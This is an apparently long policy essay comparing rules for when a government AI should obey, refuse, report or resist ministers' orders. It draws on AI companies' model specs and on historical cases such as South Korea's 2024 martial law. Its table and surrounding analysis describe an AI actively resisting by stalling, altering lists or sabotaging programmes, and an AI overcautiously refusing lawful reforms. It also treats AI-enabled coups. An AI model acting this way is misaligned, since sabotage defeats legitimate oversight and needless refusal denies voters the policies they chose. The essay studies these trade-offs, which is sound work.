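Open refusal can still be a serious obstacle. In the earlier case of the two benefit schemes, the clerks who could have made the change by hand had left, so the AI's refusal amounted to a veto. A rule that permits refusal therefore works best where the government keeps some other lawful way to do the work. But an autocrat can also respond to a refusal by looking for obedient people or a different AI.

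Reporting to a court or legislature is somewhere between refusal and resistance. If the rule names the recipient in advance and the officeholder knows about it, the government has agreed to the reporting, but an AI that chooses a journalist or a rival politician itself has begun to act on its own political judgment. Even when reporting is authorised, false alarms could subject a new minister to many investigations, and a report may achieve nothing if the minister's party controls the legislature that receives it.

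Requiring several people to authorise a grave order demands less of the AI, which has to recognise that the order is grave but not that it is wrong. The other signatories provide the protection, so if the officeholder can appoint and dismiss all of them, the rule is little better than obeying everything. If one of them belongs to the opposition and can veto anything, the rule could stop a legitimate reformer, just as an overcautious AI could.

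### What the AI companies' documents say

The model specs that Anthropic and OpenAI publish both favour refusal over active resistance. Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues. Its "many hands" passage notes that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to be one of the hands that can refuse. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks (quoted in the California Law Review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). This is close to the fourth rule, but the constitution also asks Claude to act ethically in general, so Claude may refuse other things too.

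The constitution limits how Claude may disobey. Claude can act like a "conscientious objector", a phrase that *Deconstruct* (2026) picks out in its analysis of the document's language. But it must not undermine people who have proper authority to check it, for example by telling it to stop. Askell and colleagues say that this is not blind obedience. They want Claude to accept this kind of oversight even when it is confident that it is right, because training is imperfect and a model could have harmful values or mistaken views without knowing it. They also count unhelpfulness as an error, writing that it is never "trivially 'safe'".

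OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A government agency that built a service on an OpenAI model would normally be in the developer's position, so its minister could give orders only within OpenAI's boundaries.

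The "red-line principles" in an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rule out using the models for severe harms such as crimes against humanity, terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the revised Spec with an older text and finds the red lines unchanged. The new text puts more emphasis on not breaking applicable laws, and adds that a model should not get round a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. A new section requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. They should also flag any decisions they disagree with, so they may object openly but not resort to sabotage.

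The companies differ more over whose values the AI should use. Anthropic generally prefers to develop good judgment in its model, and keeps firm rules for cases such as those where errors would be severe or flexibility would invite manipulation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* rejects training models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality". A party that distrusts Silicon Valley might prefer OpenAI's answer, but that answer also leaves more decisions to whoever writes the model's instructions.

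Neither document settles what a model built only for government will do. Askell and colleagues say they wrote the constitution for "mainline, general-access" models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A citizen therefore cannot assume that the "many hands" passage applies to a version of Claude that only the government can use. OpenAI applies its red lines "across all deployments", which appears to include government ones. But its promise never to deliberately compromise objectivity through its instructions to the model covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT. A company's promise about how people may use a model also does not guarantee that the model will refuse a use that breaks the promise.

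### Five orders under seven rules

Particular orders make the differences easier to see. Suppose a minister orders a government AI to do five things: dismiss policy staff, as the law allows; repeal a predecessor's regulation by the proper procedure; audit taxpayers from a list of opposition donors; continue a programme that a court has halted; and plan how to keep legislators from meeting to vote. Assume that the law forbids the last three, that the AI understands both the law and the facts, and that the reporting AI refuses on the same grounds as the law-following one. The entries follow from the definitions, not from tests of real systems.

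| Rule | Dismiss staff | Repeal regulation | Audit donors | Continue halted programme | Keep legislators from meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey everything | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| Refuse only plainly unlawful orders | Obeys | Obeys | Refuses if the purpose of the list is plain | Refuses if the court's ruling is clear | Refuses |
| Follow a broad body of law | Obeys | Obeys | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
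| Refuse only to help seize or entrench power | Obeys | Obeys | Probably refuses | Obeys, unless the programme helps entrench power | Refuses |
| Refuse and report | Obeys | Obeys | Refuses and reports | Refuses and tells the court | Refuses and tells the legislature |
| Several people authorise grave orders | Obeys, or waits if the dismissals count as grave | Obeys | Waits, then obeys if they agree | Waits, then obeys if they agree | Waits, then obeys if they agree |
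| Resist actively | May stall | May stall | May alter the list | May sabotage the programme | May sabotage the plan |

The first two orders are ordinary business for a new government, and most of the rules allow them, including the one that has the AI follow the law. A legitimate reformer has more to fear from an AI that misjudges the law, or one that resists on its own judgment, than from a law-following AI that works as intended. Almost every rule stops the plan against the legislature. The exceptions are the rule that the AI obey every order and, if the signatories agree to the plan, the rule that requires several approvals.

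So the choice between the moderate rules depends mainly on the audits and the halted programme. An audit of opposition donors weakens a rival party, so an AI that refuses only to entrench power should probably count it as entrenchment, but the minister will say that the audit is about tax evasion. The halted programme is even harder. If it is a road scheme, continuing it does nothing to keep the minister in office, so this AI will go on building the road in defiance of the court. Supporters of the narrow rule could say that the AI should save its refusals for attempts to take over the country, and that the courts have other ways to enforce their rulings. But a government that finds it can ignore a ruling about a road may be more willing to ignore one about an election.

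A combination could cover some of these gaps. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that the law should be the only limit on an AI, and a government could also have its AI refuse to help entrench power, even by lawful means. The AI would then refuse to help with the ten-year postponement of an election, but it could also sometimes refuse to carry out a valid law.

The table also assumes that a single AI agent receives each order in full. A minister who wanted to keep legislators from meeting probably wouldn't say so. The minister could ask one agent to close the roads around parliament for repairs and another to cancel out-of-date building passes on the same morning. Each agent, if it saw only its own task, might see no reason to refuse.

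## Step three: estimate the harm of obeying a would-be autocrat

A ruler who wants to escape removal needs other people to draft decrees, trace opponents and guard buildings, and any of them may refuse, stall or talk to a reporter. To estimate the harm of an AI that does this work without question, someone behind the veil needs to know how often officeholders try to escape removal and how often human officials have stopped them.

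### What an obedient AI adds

Rob Wiblin pointed out in an 80,000 Hours interview with Tom Davidson that even Vladimir Putin can't collect the taxes or hold the army's guns himself. A ruler who depends on other people has to keep them reasonably content. If AI ended this dependence, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns it could, strikes would lose much of their force, and the ruler could later replace even the allies who helped with the takeover. A coup may not require a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other units from intervening.

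That account assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and that already works inside key institutions. Selective prosecution needs far less. Suppose a minister wants to find something wrong with the taxes of 100,000 opposition donors. If a human auditor needs a day for each file, the job will take about 450 auditors a year, and one of them will probably tell somebody. An AI that can read tax files might finish in days, with only three or four people knowing about it. Many people make mistakes on their taxes, so each audit might be justified on its own, even though it is an abuse to choose people for audit because they donated to the opposition.

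A leak gives other institutions a chance to stop an order. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, recall that a career official's disclosure drew attention to the first Trump administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine. Impeachment proceedings followed. Goodwin and Salem describe the civil service as an early warning system for Congress, which can't foresee every misuse of a new technology. If an AI handles the order and keeps it confidential, Congress has to find out some other way.

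### In one night or over ten years

*Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) defines a self-coup as a rapid, illegal grab for power by a sitting leader. A gradual takeover might begin with a new election law, continue with the appointment of friendly judges and end with a loyal board at the public broadcaster. Every step may be lawful, which makes the pattern hard for an AI to recognise. *Understanding and Responding to Global Democratic Backsliding* (Carothers and Press, 2022) finds that leaders differ in their motives and methods but all concentrate on weakening the institutions meant to keep them in check.

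Elected leaders have become a bigger threat to democracy than they were during the Cold War. According to *The Populist Harm to Democracy* (2018), coups and civil wars caused nearly three quarters of democratic collapses between 1960 and 1990. Since the Cold War ended, elected leaders have caused a little over half of collapses.

Obedience probably matters more in a self-coup than in a gradual takeover, because the leader of a self-coup needs many people to do something plainly illegal within hours. If a few of them hesitate, the attempt may collapse. In a gradual takeover, an official who applies a valid new statute usually has no unlawful order to refuse.

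### South Korea, 3 December 2024

At 10:28 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television. South Korea's constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members of the National Assembly demands it, so Yoon had to prevent a vote. About 1,900 police officers blocked the Assembly's entrances, according to I-CONnect, the blog of the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*, and some lawmakers climbed over the walls. More than 200 soldiers arrived around midnight.

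The head of the army's special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon ordered him by phone to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. He did not do it. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the capital's garrison, said he received a similar order from his superior and told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that the chief of military counterintelligence asked him to help locate politicians for arrest, and that he did not help. Yoon disputed much of this testimony.

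Shortly after 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law and nobody voted against. Yoon's cabinet lifted it before dawn.

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025 by eight votes to none. The court said the Assembly was able to vote quickly partly because citizens resisted and partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

The criminal cases have taken longer. In February 2026 a Seoul district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The presiding judge held that Yoon had broken his duty to keep the military politically neutral (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Yoon appealed. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports a separate, final sentence of seven years for failing to let the cabinet deliberate, for a falsified proclamation that he later destroyed, and for using presidential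 guards to resist arrest.

On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years in prison, reduced from 30, for sending drones into North Korea. He had hoped to provoke an attack that would justify martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). He has won one case, on a perjury charge. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026) reports that judges accepted that he had intended to call a cabinet meeting, and thought he had probably tried to meet the minimum requirements for declaring martial law. So even a leader attempting a sudden seizure of power may want to appear to follow legal procedure.

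### What a compliant AI would have changed

An AI that obeyed every order would have mattered more to some parts of this plan than to others. The last column below is a judgment about what might have happened.

| Step | What people did | What a compliant AI might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Provoke North Korea | Commanders sent the drones | Fewer people would have known the purpose |
| Consult the cabinet | Yoon called 11 ministers but, several said, only informed them | Little, because the law requires ministers |
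| Falsify the proclamation | Yoon's office produced a false record, and he later destroyed it | It could have made a more convincing forgery, unless its logs kept the original |
| Seal off the Assembly | Police blocked the gates, but lawmakers climbed the walls | It could have spotted the gaps and sent officers there |
| Find politicians to arrest | The deputy intelligence chief did not help | It could have traced their phones in minutes |
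| Drag lawmakers out | Commanders stalled | Little without robots or drones able to use force; with them, perhaps everything |
| Obey the Assembly's vote | The cabinet lifted martial law | Armed machines loyal to Yoon might have stayed in place |

The margin was smaller than a unanimous vote suggests. Yoon's opponents needed 151 votes and had 190, so the vote would have failed if the police had kept out or arrested another 40 lawmakers. Even an unarmed AI could have helped with that by watching the cameras along the wall and telling willing officers where to stand.

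It's unclear whether it would have been enough. Crowds had gathered outside, and the soldiers in the building were still human. But one of the people who hesitated that night was an intelligence official whose task was mostly searching data, and software could take over that kind of task much sooner than a soldier's.

### When officials comply, or refuse in vain

South Korea also provides evidence that officials obey. The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, deployed hundreds of officers to support martial law. Newsday (2025) reported that the Constitutional Court removed him a year later for trying to keep lawmakers from reaching the chamber. Presidential guards resisted Yoon's arrest weeks after the Assembly impeached him, when they had every reason to know that martial law had failed.

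Refusal can also fail because the leader finds somebody else to carry out the order. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third in line dismissed the prosecutor. Yet the refusals caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned ten months later. If an obedient AI had received the order, there would have been no refusals to warn the public.

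In Hungary, the civil service did not stop a much slower change. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Viktor Orbán's government gradually removed checks on its own power after 2010, interfered with elections and restricted the press. The report is from the V-Dem Institute, which asks thousands of experts to rate countries. Hungary's score on the institute's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.45 between 2009 and 2025. V-Dem has classed the country as an autocracy since 2018.

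In 2010, Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament, enough to amend the constitution. The officials who carried out the new rules were mostly applying valid law, so they would have needed a political reason to refuse. Replacing them with an obedient AI would probably have changed little about the early steps. It might have mattered more later, once the government wanted to watch or punish its critics.

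Nord and colleagues classify Mexico as an electoral autocracy from 2024 onward. By then, a left-wing government had held power for six years and introduced elections for judges. An AI that followed a validly amended constitution would have helped organise those elections.

### How often elected leaders turn autocratic

The chooser needs to know what share of elected officeholders try to escape removal, but nobody has measured exactly that share. The available datasets count different things, and most mix democracies with autocracies.

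Self-coups are the easiest to count. Goldsmith found 147 between 1950 and 2022, across all kinds of regime. A similar tally of 148 attempts between 1946 and the start of 2021 includes 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. If the world had 60 democracies in an average year, those 38 attempts took place over 4,500 country-years (60 countries times 75 years). That is about 0.8% a year for each democracy, or 3.4% over a four-year term. The number of democracies is an assumption. With 40, the four-year figure is about 5%, and with 80 it is 2.5%.

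Gradual takeovers are more common. V-Dem looks for small annual declines in a country's electoral democracy score that add up to more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nord and colleagues cite 105 such episodes over the past 25 years. Of the 44 still under way in 2025, 28 began in democracies. If the same proportion holds for all 105, then about 67 began in democracies, or 2.7 a year. Assuming 90 democracies, close to the 87 V-Dem counted in 2025, each has a 3% chance of starting a serious decline in a given year, and about a 12% chance over a four-year term.

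Of those 28 democracies, 15 (54%) have already broken down. Multiplying the 12% by this share gives a chance of a little over 6% that a term will begin a decline that ends in autocracy.

*The Populist Harm to Democracy* counts leaders instead of countries. It defines populists as leaders who claim to speak for the "true people" against corrupt elites. Among elected leaders who took office after 1990, it finds that 6% of non-populists presided over democratic backsliding, compared with 23% or 24% of populists. But it uses a low threshold for backsliding, a fall of one point on a scale from −10 to 10, and many leaders who meet it can still be removed from office.

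| What counts as turning autocratic | Rough chance |
|---|---|
| Attempting a self-coup | 2.5% to 5% per term |
| Starting a decline that ends in autocracy | 6% per term |
| Presiding over any measurable backsliding | 6% per non-populist leader, 23% to 24% per populist |
| Starting a substantial decline | 12% per term |

A chooser who wants one number could reasonably assume a 5% chance that each officeholder is a would-be autocrat, and test the conclusion at 3% and 12%. The 5% matches the illustrative figure of one in 20 used earlier to calculate the chance of getting an autocrat in four elections.

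Some errors push the estimate up, because V-Dem's episodes include military coups, as in Mali and Niger, and declines led by the legislature. Peru has had seven presidents since its decline began in 2021, so an overly powerful president is very unlikely to be the cause. The estimate may also be too low in one respect, since eight of the 13 democracies that have survived so far entered V-Dem's list only in the past two years, and some may still break down.

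Baturo and Tolstrup's *Incumbent takeovers* (2023) counts 495 takeovers by 279 leaders between 1918 and 2019. The data include dictators and leave out leaders who never tried, so they can't show how common takeovers are among leaders generally. But the average is nearly 1.8 takeovers per leader, which suggests that someone who has expanded their power once may well do it again. An AI that helps with the first takeover may therefore be partly responsible for later ones too.

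Individual democracies can also differ greatly from the average. Davidson notes that the most extreme declines have not started in mature democracies like the United States. Nord and colleagues now classify the United States as autocratizing, mainly because power has rapidly become concentrated in the presidency, although they find its elections largely unaffected so far. That judgment rests on expert ratings, which the president's supporters may well dispute. A chooser in an old democracy could start with an estimate below 5%, but has little reason to start near zero.

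Of the populist governments elected between 1990 and 2014, five of the 13 on the right (38%) reduced civil liberties and political rights, as did five of the 15 on the left (33%). With so few cases, the difference is almost no evidence that either side is more likely to do so.

The harm varies as much as the odds. South Korea's martial law lasted about six hours, though it also shook financial markets and paralysed diplomacy. Venezuela fell from 8 to −4 on the 21-point scale under Hugo Chávez, who governed until he died. On average, political rights fall by 13% under populist governments and press freedom by 7%. The comparison of the two errors covers how much more to count a loss that nobody can reverse.

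### Davidson's estimate for an AI-enabled coup

Davidson has put the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over 30 years, or about 1.4% per four-year term if the risk is constant. The historical range of 3% to 12% per term looks much higher, equivalent to 20% to 62% over 30 years.

Davidson's figure and the historical range describe different events, so they do not conflict. Davidson's figure is a personal judgment about a technology with no track record. It covers only takeovers that depend on advanced AI, which Forethought says could be led by heads of AI companies or military officers as well as by a president. The historical range covers failed attempts and declines that stopped short of dictatorship, in fragile democracies as well as strong ones. Adding the two would double-count a president who used AI in a self-coup.

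Only part of Davidson's 10% is relevant to choosing an obedience rule. A rule about which of a president's orders to refuse does little against a company executive who has secretly made the AI loyal to himself. The estimate also omits a relevant risk, because a merely obedient AI could help with an ordinary, slow takeover that Davidson would not call an AI-enabled coup.

### Would obedient AI attract autocrats?

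All these rates come from a world in which leaders had to rely on people. Let *a* be the chance that an officeholder tries to escape removal, and *s* the chance that the attempt succeeds. The risk per term is *a* × *s*, or 2.7% if *a* is 5% and *s* is V-Dem's 54%.

If obedient AI affects only *s*, the risk will less than double. Human officials, courts and voters together already fail to save democracy about half the time, so raising *s* to 100% would bring the risk to 5%. In practice it would rise by less, because courts and voters would still be there. But if better odds of success also raised *a* from 5% to 8%, the risk could reach 8%, about three times its starting level. Obedient AI may therefore add more risk by encouraging attempts than by helping each one succeed.

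There are good reasons to expect more attempts. Forethought suggests that leaders may consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of coups and self-coups since 1945, found that coup attempts are more likely when they have a better chance of success. It also found that leaders who extend their power through self-coups last longer than leaders installed by coups, so a sitting president may have more to gain than a general. The coup result concerns people trying to enter office by force, but a president who is likely to lose the next election could make a similar calculation.

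Incumbents could respond to obedient AI within a single term. A change in who runs for office would take longer to have an effect, since parties would have to choose different candidates and voters would have to elect them. That effect is also harder to predict, because a government that can carry out orders quickly would attract people with ambitious lawful programmes as well as would-be autocrats.

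Yoon's case is some evidence against the idea that many more leaders would try to seize power if success were more likely. He went ahead although he needed hundreds of soldiers and police officers to cooperate, and many did so reluctantly. If leaders misjudge their chances that badly, improving those chances may not greatly change how many of them try. An AI that keeps reliable records, and lets a court or legislature read them, could also deter a plotter who would have trusted a few loyal officers to stay quiet.

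Better evidence could come from comparing countries where the law protects officials' jobs with similar countries where leaders can replace officials at will. If power grabs were no more common in the second group, past rates would be a fair guide to a future with obedient AI. The comparison could mislead, though, because leaders who plan to entrench themselves often purge the civil service first.

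If officeholders are more likely to try to seize power when they see an opportunity, an AI that refuses to help could prevent some attempts from starting. For this to work, they would have to know about the refusals in advance and believe that nobody could quietly switch them off.

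## Step four: estimate the harm of obstructing a legitimate reformer

Refusals that no officeholder can switch off would restrain honest leaders as well as would-be autocrats. If one officeholder in 20 is a would-be autocrat, the other 19 will mostly give lawful orders that a government AI should carry out. If it refuses one, people may go without a hospital that parliament has voted to build, or keep paying a tax they elected a government to abolish.

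### What voters lose

Voters choose between programmes, but a programme has no effect until officials or software carry it out. If an unelected AI declines to do so, voters get the minister they chose without the policies they voted for. They are also less able to judge the government, because they can't tell whether a policy works if it never started, and a minister who would have failed anyway can blame the AI.

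This complaint is much stronger when the AI refuses because of its own guess about what is right, or because of a limit set by a company, than when it refuses because of a statute, which an elected legislature passed and can repeal. Companies' power to set such limits was at issue in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

James Rogan, a former US foreign service officer, argues in the Washington Examiner's *AI can help fix America's quasi-deep state* that the federal bureaucracy must follow the president's directives because the president executes the laws. He wants Donald Trump to use AI to shrink the workforce and ensure that the remaining officials are loyal to the president "and his successors".

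Those three words also mean that if a Democrat wins the next election and tells the same system to restore every regulation Trump repealed, it must start work. Some of Trump's supporters might not like that. Rogan's reasoning doesn't depend on party, so it applies to lawful orders from any president. It doesn't cover unlawful orders. Rogan writes that officials owe complete allegiance to both the Constitution and the president, but does not explain which comes first if a president orders something unconstitutional.

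Rogan's examples support the argument less well. One is Singapore's civil service, but the same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so its officials have not had to switch from one party's programme to another's. Rogan also complains that the intelligence services told President George W. Bush what he wanted to hear about Iraqi weapons. An AI built for loyalty could easily do the same. Presidents of either party would do better with a system that carries out their policies and still gives them bad news.

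### Fifteen years after *Brown*

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court ruled that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Ten years later, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Public Education* (1964) counted only 34,109 Black pupils in classes with white pupils in the 11 former Confederate states, or 1.2% of the region's Black pupils. In the border states, such as Maryland and Missouri, the figure was 54.8%. The two regions differed in other ways, but the gap gives some idea of how much resistance to the ruling mattered. The Southern Education Reporting Service (1964) found that the Southern number almost doubled that autumn, to 63,850, still only a little over 2%.

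Governors, legislatures and school boards all took part. State legislatures produced 96 measures on schools and race in 1956, according to figures printed alongside Leeson's *Fewer Than One in Ten Negroes Attending Schools with Whites* (1964), and Louisiana passed 131 over the decade. Under Alabama's pupil placement law, officials decided each child's school case by case. The state's board of education also ordered a high school to close and told one county to pay grants to white pupils at private segregated schools.

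In Birmingham, Alabama, open defiance of school desegregation ended much sooner than the legal process. In 1963, under a federal court order, the school board agreed to admit five Black pupils to three white schools. Governor George Wallace sent state troopers, who turned Black pupils away on 9 September. A federal judge ordered Wallace to stop interfering, President John F. Kennedy took control of the state's National Guard, and Black pupils went to class the next day. But the following year an appeals court was still setting a minimum timetable for the rest of the system, which added a few grades at a time and would not have reached all of them until 1969.

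Federal money and tougher court orders eventually ended the resistance. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 made federal funding conditional on desegregation, and a 1965 education law made the grants large. *Paying for Progress* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2009) compared districts that stood to lose different amounts. For each extra $100 per pupil at stake, in 2007 dollars, a district was over 8 percentage points more likely to have at least 2% of its Black pupils in desegregated schools. Districts tended to do just enough to collect the money. The average district would have needed $1,200 per pupil to reach that level, which was 72% of what Southern schools spent per pupil in the early 1960s.

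About half of Southern districts eventually came under a court order. In October 1969, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Holmes County Board of Education* that districts must end their dual school systems immediately. Time's *Integration Now* reported that 1,534 districts were still classified as segregated, including some in the border states. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reported that fifteen years after *Brown*, only one in six Black pupils in the South attended a desegregated school.

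A child who started first grade in the autumn of 1954 would have finished high school in 1966. The reform succeeded too late to improve that child's education, so obstruction can do permanent harm even when it eventually fails.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Wallace had won an election, although many Black Southerners could not vote, and the Supreme Court had allowed some delay by asking for desegregation "with all deliberate speed". The case also shows that obedience can obstruct reform. An AI that did whatever Wallace ordered would have helped keep Black children out of white schools, while one that followed the federal courts' reading of the Constitution would have enrolled them. When two levels of government disagree, the greatest obstacle to a reformer at one level may be an AI that obeys the other.

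### Edwin Stanton and Andrew Johnson

Andrew Johnson became president when Abraham Lincoln died in 1865. Johnson wanted to readmit the defeated Southern states on lenient terms and opposed the Fourteenth Amendment, which guaranteed citizenship and equal protection of the law to formerly enslaved people. The secretary of war, Edwin Stanton, sided with Johnson's Republican opponents in Congress. Stanton once kept information about riots in New Orleans from Johnson, according to the National Park Service's *Andrew Johnson and Impeachment*.

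In 1867 Congress overrode President Andrew Johnson's veto to pass the Tenure of Office Act, which barred presidents from dismissing officials the Senate had confirmed without the Senate's consent. Johnson dismissed Secretary of War Edwin Stanton anyway in February 1868. Stanton refused to leave and barricaded himself in the War Department for weeks. The House of Representatives impeached Johnson, and the Senate came within one vote of removing him.

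Whether Stanton was protecting the country or defying its president depends largely on one's opinion of Johnson, and historians' opinions have changed. Lenihan (1986), in *Reputation and History*, found that Johnson's reputation rose when scholars disapproved of Radical Reconstruction, the Republican programme for the South that included votes for Black men, and fell when they approved of it. From the late 1920s, many described him as a hero for standing up to the Radicals. The National Constitution Center's *Andrew Johnson* (2019) notes that a 1948 ranking put him 19th of 29 presidents, while a 2010 survey put him last. Gordon-Reed (2026), in *Andrew Johnson*, notes that he is still near the bottom.

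Someone choosing behind the veil cannot judge Stanton by whether Johnson's policies were good, because the next president in that position might be one they support. Johnson also broadly fits the definition of a legitimate officeholder, since Congress could remove him and nearly did. A rule that protects legitimate reformers will therefore protect some whose aims most people later find repugnant.

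The chooser can still judge Stanton's methods. Withholding the information was active resistance, and it left Johnson making decisions without the facts. Refusing to leave was at least open, so the Senate and the public could take sides. Stanton also had a statute to rely on, and the Supreme Court did not rule such laws unconstitutional until 1926. An AI that tried to follow the law in 1868 might have made the same mistake in good faith. Even an AI that refused only until a court could rule might have done serious damage, because Johnson had about a year left in office.

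### What disagreement costs in ordinary years

Most officials who dislike a president keep doing their jobs, though perhaps a little worse. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) measured how much worse officers who buy services and construction work for the US government perform in this situation. They linked federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, and then with 1,079,923 contracts handled by more than 15,000 officers.

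The study compared each officer's contracts under a president of their own party with the same officer's contracts under a president of the other party, adjusting for the date, the department and the type of purchase. Comparing Democratic officers with Republican ones would have been misleading, since they might work in different departments or buy different things.

When the president and the contracting officer belonged to opposing parties, cost overruns were higher by about 1% of the contract's initial value. The average overrun was 18.6%, so this made overruns about 6% larger. The effect was concentrated in contracts worth at least $25,000, where it was 1.8% of the initial value, or $18,000 on a $1 million contract. Long contracts also had longer delays. The effect on costs was about the same size when Barack Obama replaced Bush as when Trump replaced Obama, so it does not seem to have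 been specific to one party's officers.

Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that officers got harder contracts or heavier workloads under the other party's presidents. They think morale is the most likely cause. In a large government survey, employees reported working harder and identifying more with their agency's mission when their party held the White House. But the survey did not ask which party people supported, so the researchers estimated it from each person's department, sex and minority status. The evidence on morale is therefore weaker than the evidence on costs.

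One percent may understate the harm of disagreement, because most of these purchases were probably not very controversial, and the records leave out sensitive departments such as Defense. Disagreement can do more harm when officials care about the policy itself. Spenkuch and colleagues cite reports that staff at the Environmental Protection Agency refused to comply with Trump's rollback of environmental rules, leaked confidential information or resigned.

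An AI that buys things for the government need not become less motivated when the party it favors loses an election. It could therefore serve a legitimate reformer better than today's officials do, even if it sometimes refuses. If each wrongful refusal added 20% to the cost of a contract, the AI would have to wrongly refuse one contract in 20 to match the 1% cost increase that Spenkuch and colleagues found. The 20% is only illustrative, and it leaves out the harm done when a refusal stops a policy entirely. The comparison also assumes that the AI treats both parties alike, which would need to be tested.

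### One model in every office

Human officials rarely all refuse the same order. Suppose a minister sends an order to 1,000 local offices, and the official in each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. About 900 offices will carry it out. The minister can send people from those offices to help the rest, and can show voters that the policy works.

Now suppose the same AI model runs all 1,000 offices and has a 10% chance of mistaking the order for an abuse. Either every office carries out the order or none does. The average is still 900, but the government now faces a 10% risk that the whole policy stops immediately. Real models are less uniform, because their answers can vary with the wording of an order and the files they are given, but copies of one model are still likely to make many of the same mistakes.

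If the harm were proportional to the number of closed offices and the length of the delay, this uniformity would not make the average harm worse. The length of each kind of refusal would matter instead. If reluctant officials take two years to comply but engineers can correct the model in a month, the AI's delay is one twenty-fourth as long. But a complete stop can do more than proportional harm, because no working offices are left to take over. If every benefits office stops paying, for example, claimants cannot get help in the next town.

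Alabama's experience suggests why obstruction from a single source can be easier to correct. In February 1964 its state board of education gave up its claim to control local school boards, after the state's highest court advised that it had no such power. According to the 1964 report by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, the retreat was also meant to avoid a single desegregation order covering the whole state. The plaintiffs in one case had asked for such an order, and the federal court declined to grant it for the time being. As long as each district decided for itself, opponents of segregation had to fight many separate cases. If one AI model had been refusing the transfers in every district, one successful lawsuit might have ended the obstruction.

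But a month may be optimistic. Changing an AI's instructions takes minutes, but if the refusal comes from its training, engineers may have to retrain the model. They would then have to check that they have not removed other refusals that people wanted to keep. The supplier may also object to the change. A process that lets a minister get any refusal removed in an afternoon would let a would-be autocrat do the same, so the correction needs to be quick without being the minister's decision alone.

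A government could reduce the risk of a complete stop by using two models from different companies. If each has an independent 10% chance of refusing a lawful order, the chance that both refuse falls to 1%, but the chance that at least one refuses rises to 19%. Using two models therefore helps if either can do the whole job, but makes obstruction more likely if both have to approve every order.

### When delay costs lives

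A month's wait may be tolerable for a change to the tax code but disastrous in an epidemic. Suppose 1,000 people are infected and the number doubles every three days. If an AI's refusal delays an effective response by six days, 4,000 people will be infected when the response begins. If 1% of infected people die, the 3,000 extra infections will cause about 30 more deaths, not counting deaths among people they go on to infect.

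Emergency orders are also more likely than most to look like abuses. A health minister fighting an epidemic may want to combine hospital records with phone locations, close public places and spend money before parliament has approved it. An AI that has learned to be suspicious of mass tracking and sudden new powers might refuse all three.

An AI cannot obey every order that an officeholder calls an emergency measure, since Yoon also presented martial law as a response to a threat. But it could check whether the order would help keep the officeholder in power, as closing parliament would and delivering vaccines would not. If an order could serve either to address an emergency or to keep the officeholder in power, a rule might let the AI comply for a short time and keep a full record of what it does. For example, it could combine the hospital and phone records for 14 days, then stop unless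 the legislature voted to continue.

Temporary compliance does not work for orders that cannot be reversed. If an AI opens a dam to save a city, it cannot undo the flooding that destroys homes downstream. Such an order needs approval from a second person who is available at any hour, because waiting days for approval would have the same effect as refusing.

Even in an emergency, people may disagree about who is obstructing whom. In 2020, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention clashed with the Trump administration over what to tell the public about COVID-19. Spenkuch and colleagues recount that an administration spokesman accused the agency of harbouring a "resistance unit". An AI that published only the messages the president approved would have ended the argument, but the public might have received worse advice. Whether that would have saved lives or led to more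 deaths depends on which messages were right, and the president's election does not determine that, although it may have given him the authority to decide.

### The previous government's advantage

Obstruction favours the previous government, because its policies continue until new orders take effect. If an AI's objections delay a new government's main reforms by one year in a four-year term, voters spend a quarter of that term under policies they may have just voted out.

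A one-year delay doesn't necessarily favour either of two parties that take turns in office. Each loses the first year of its term, but its policies last an extra year after it leaves. The party that wants fewer changes will mind the delay less, though. The AI could also be more suspicious of some kinds of change than others. If it readily cancelled payments but questioned every new one, it would help parties that want a smaller state, and the reverse would help their opponents. A chooser who did not know which side they were on would want the AI to apply the same standard to cancelling payments as to starting them.

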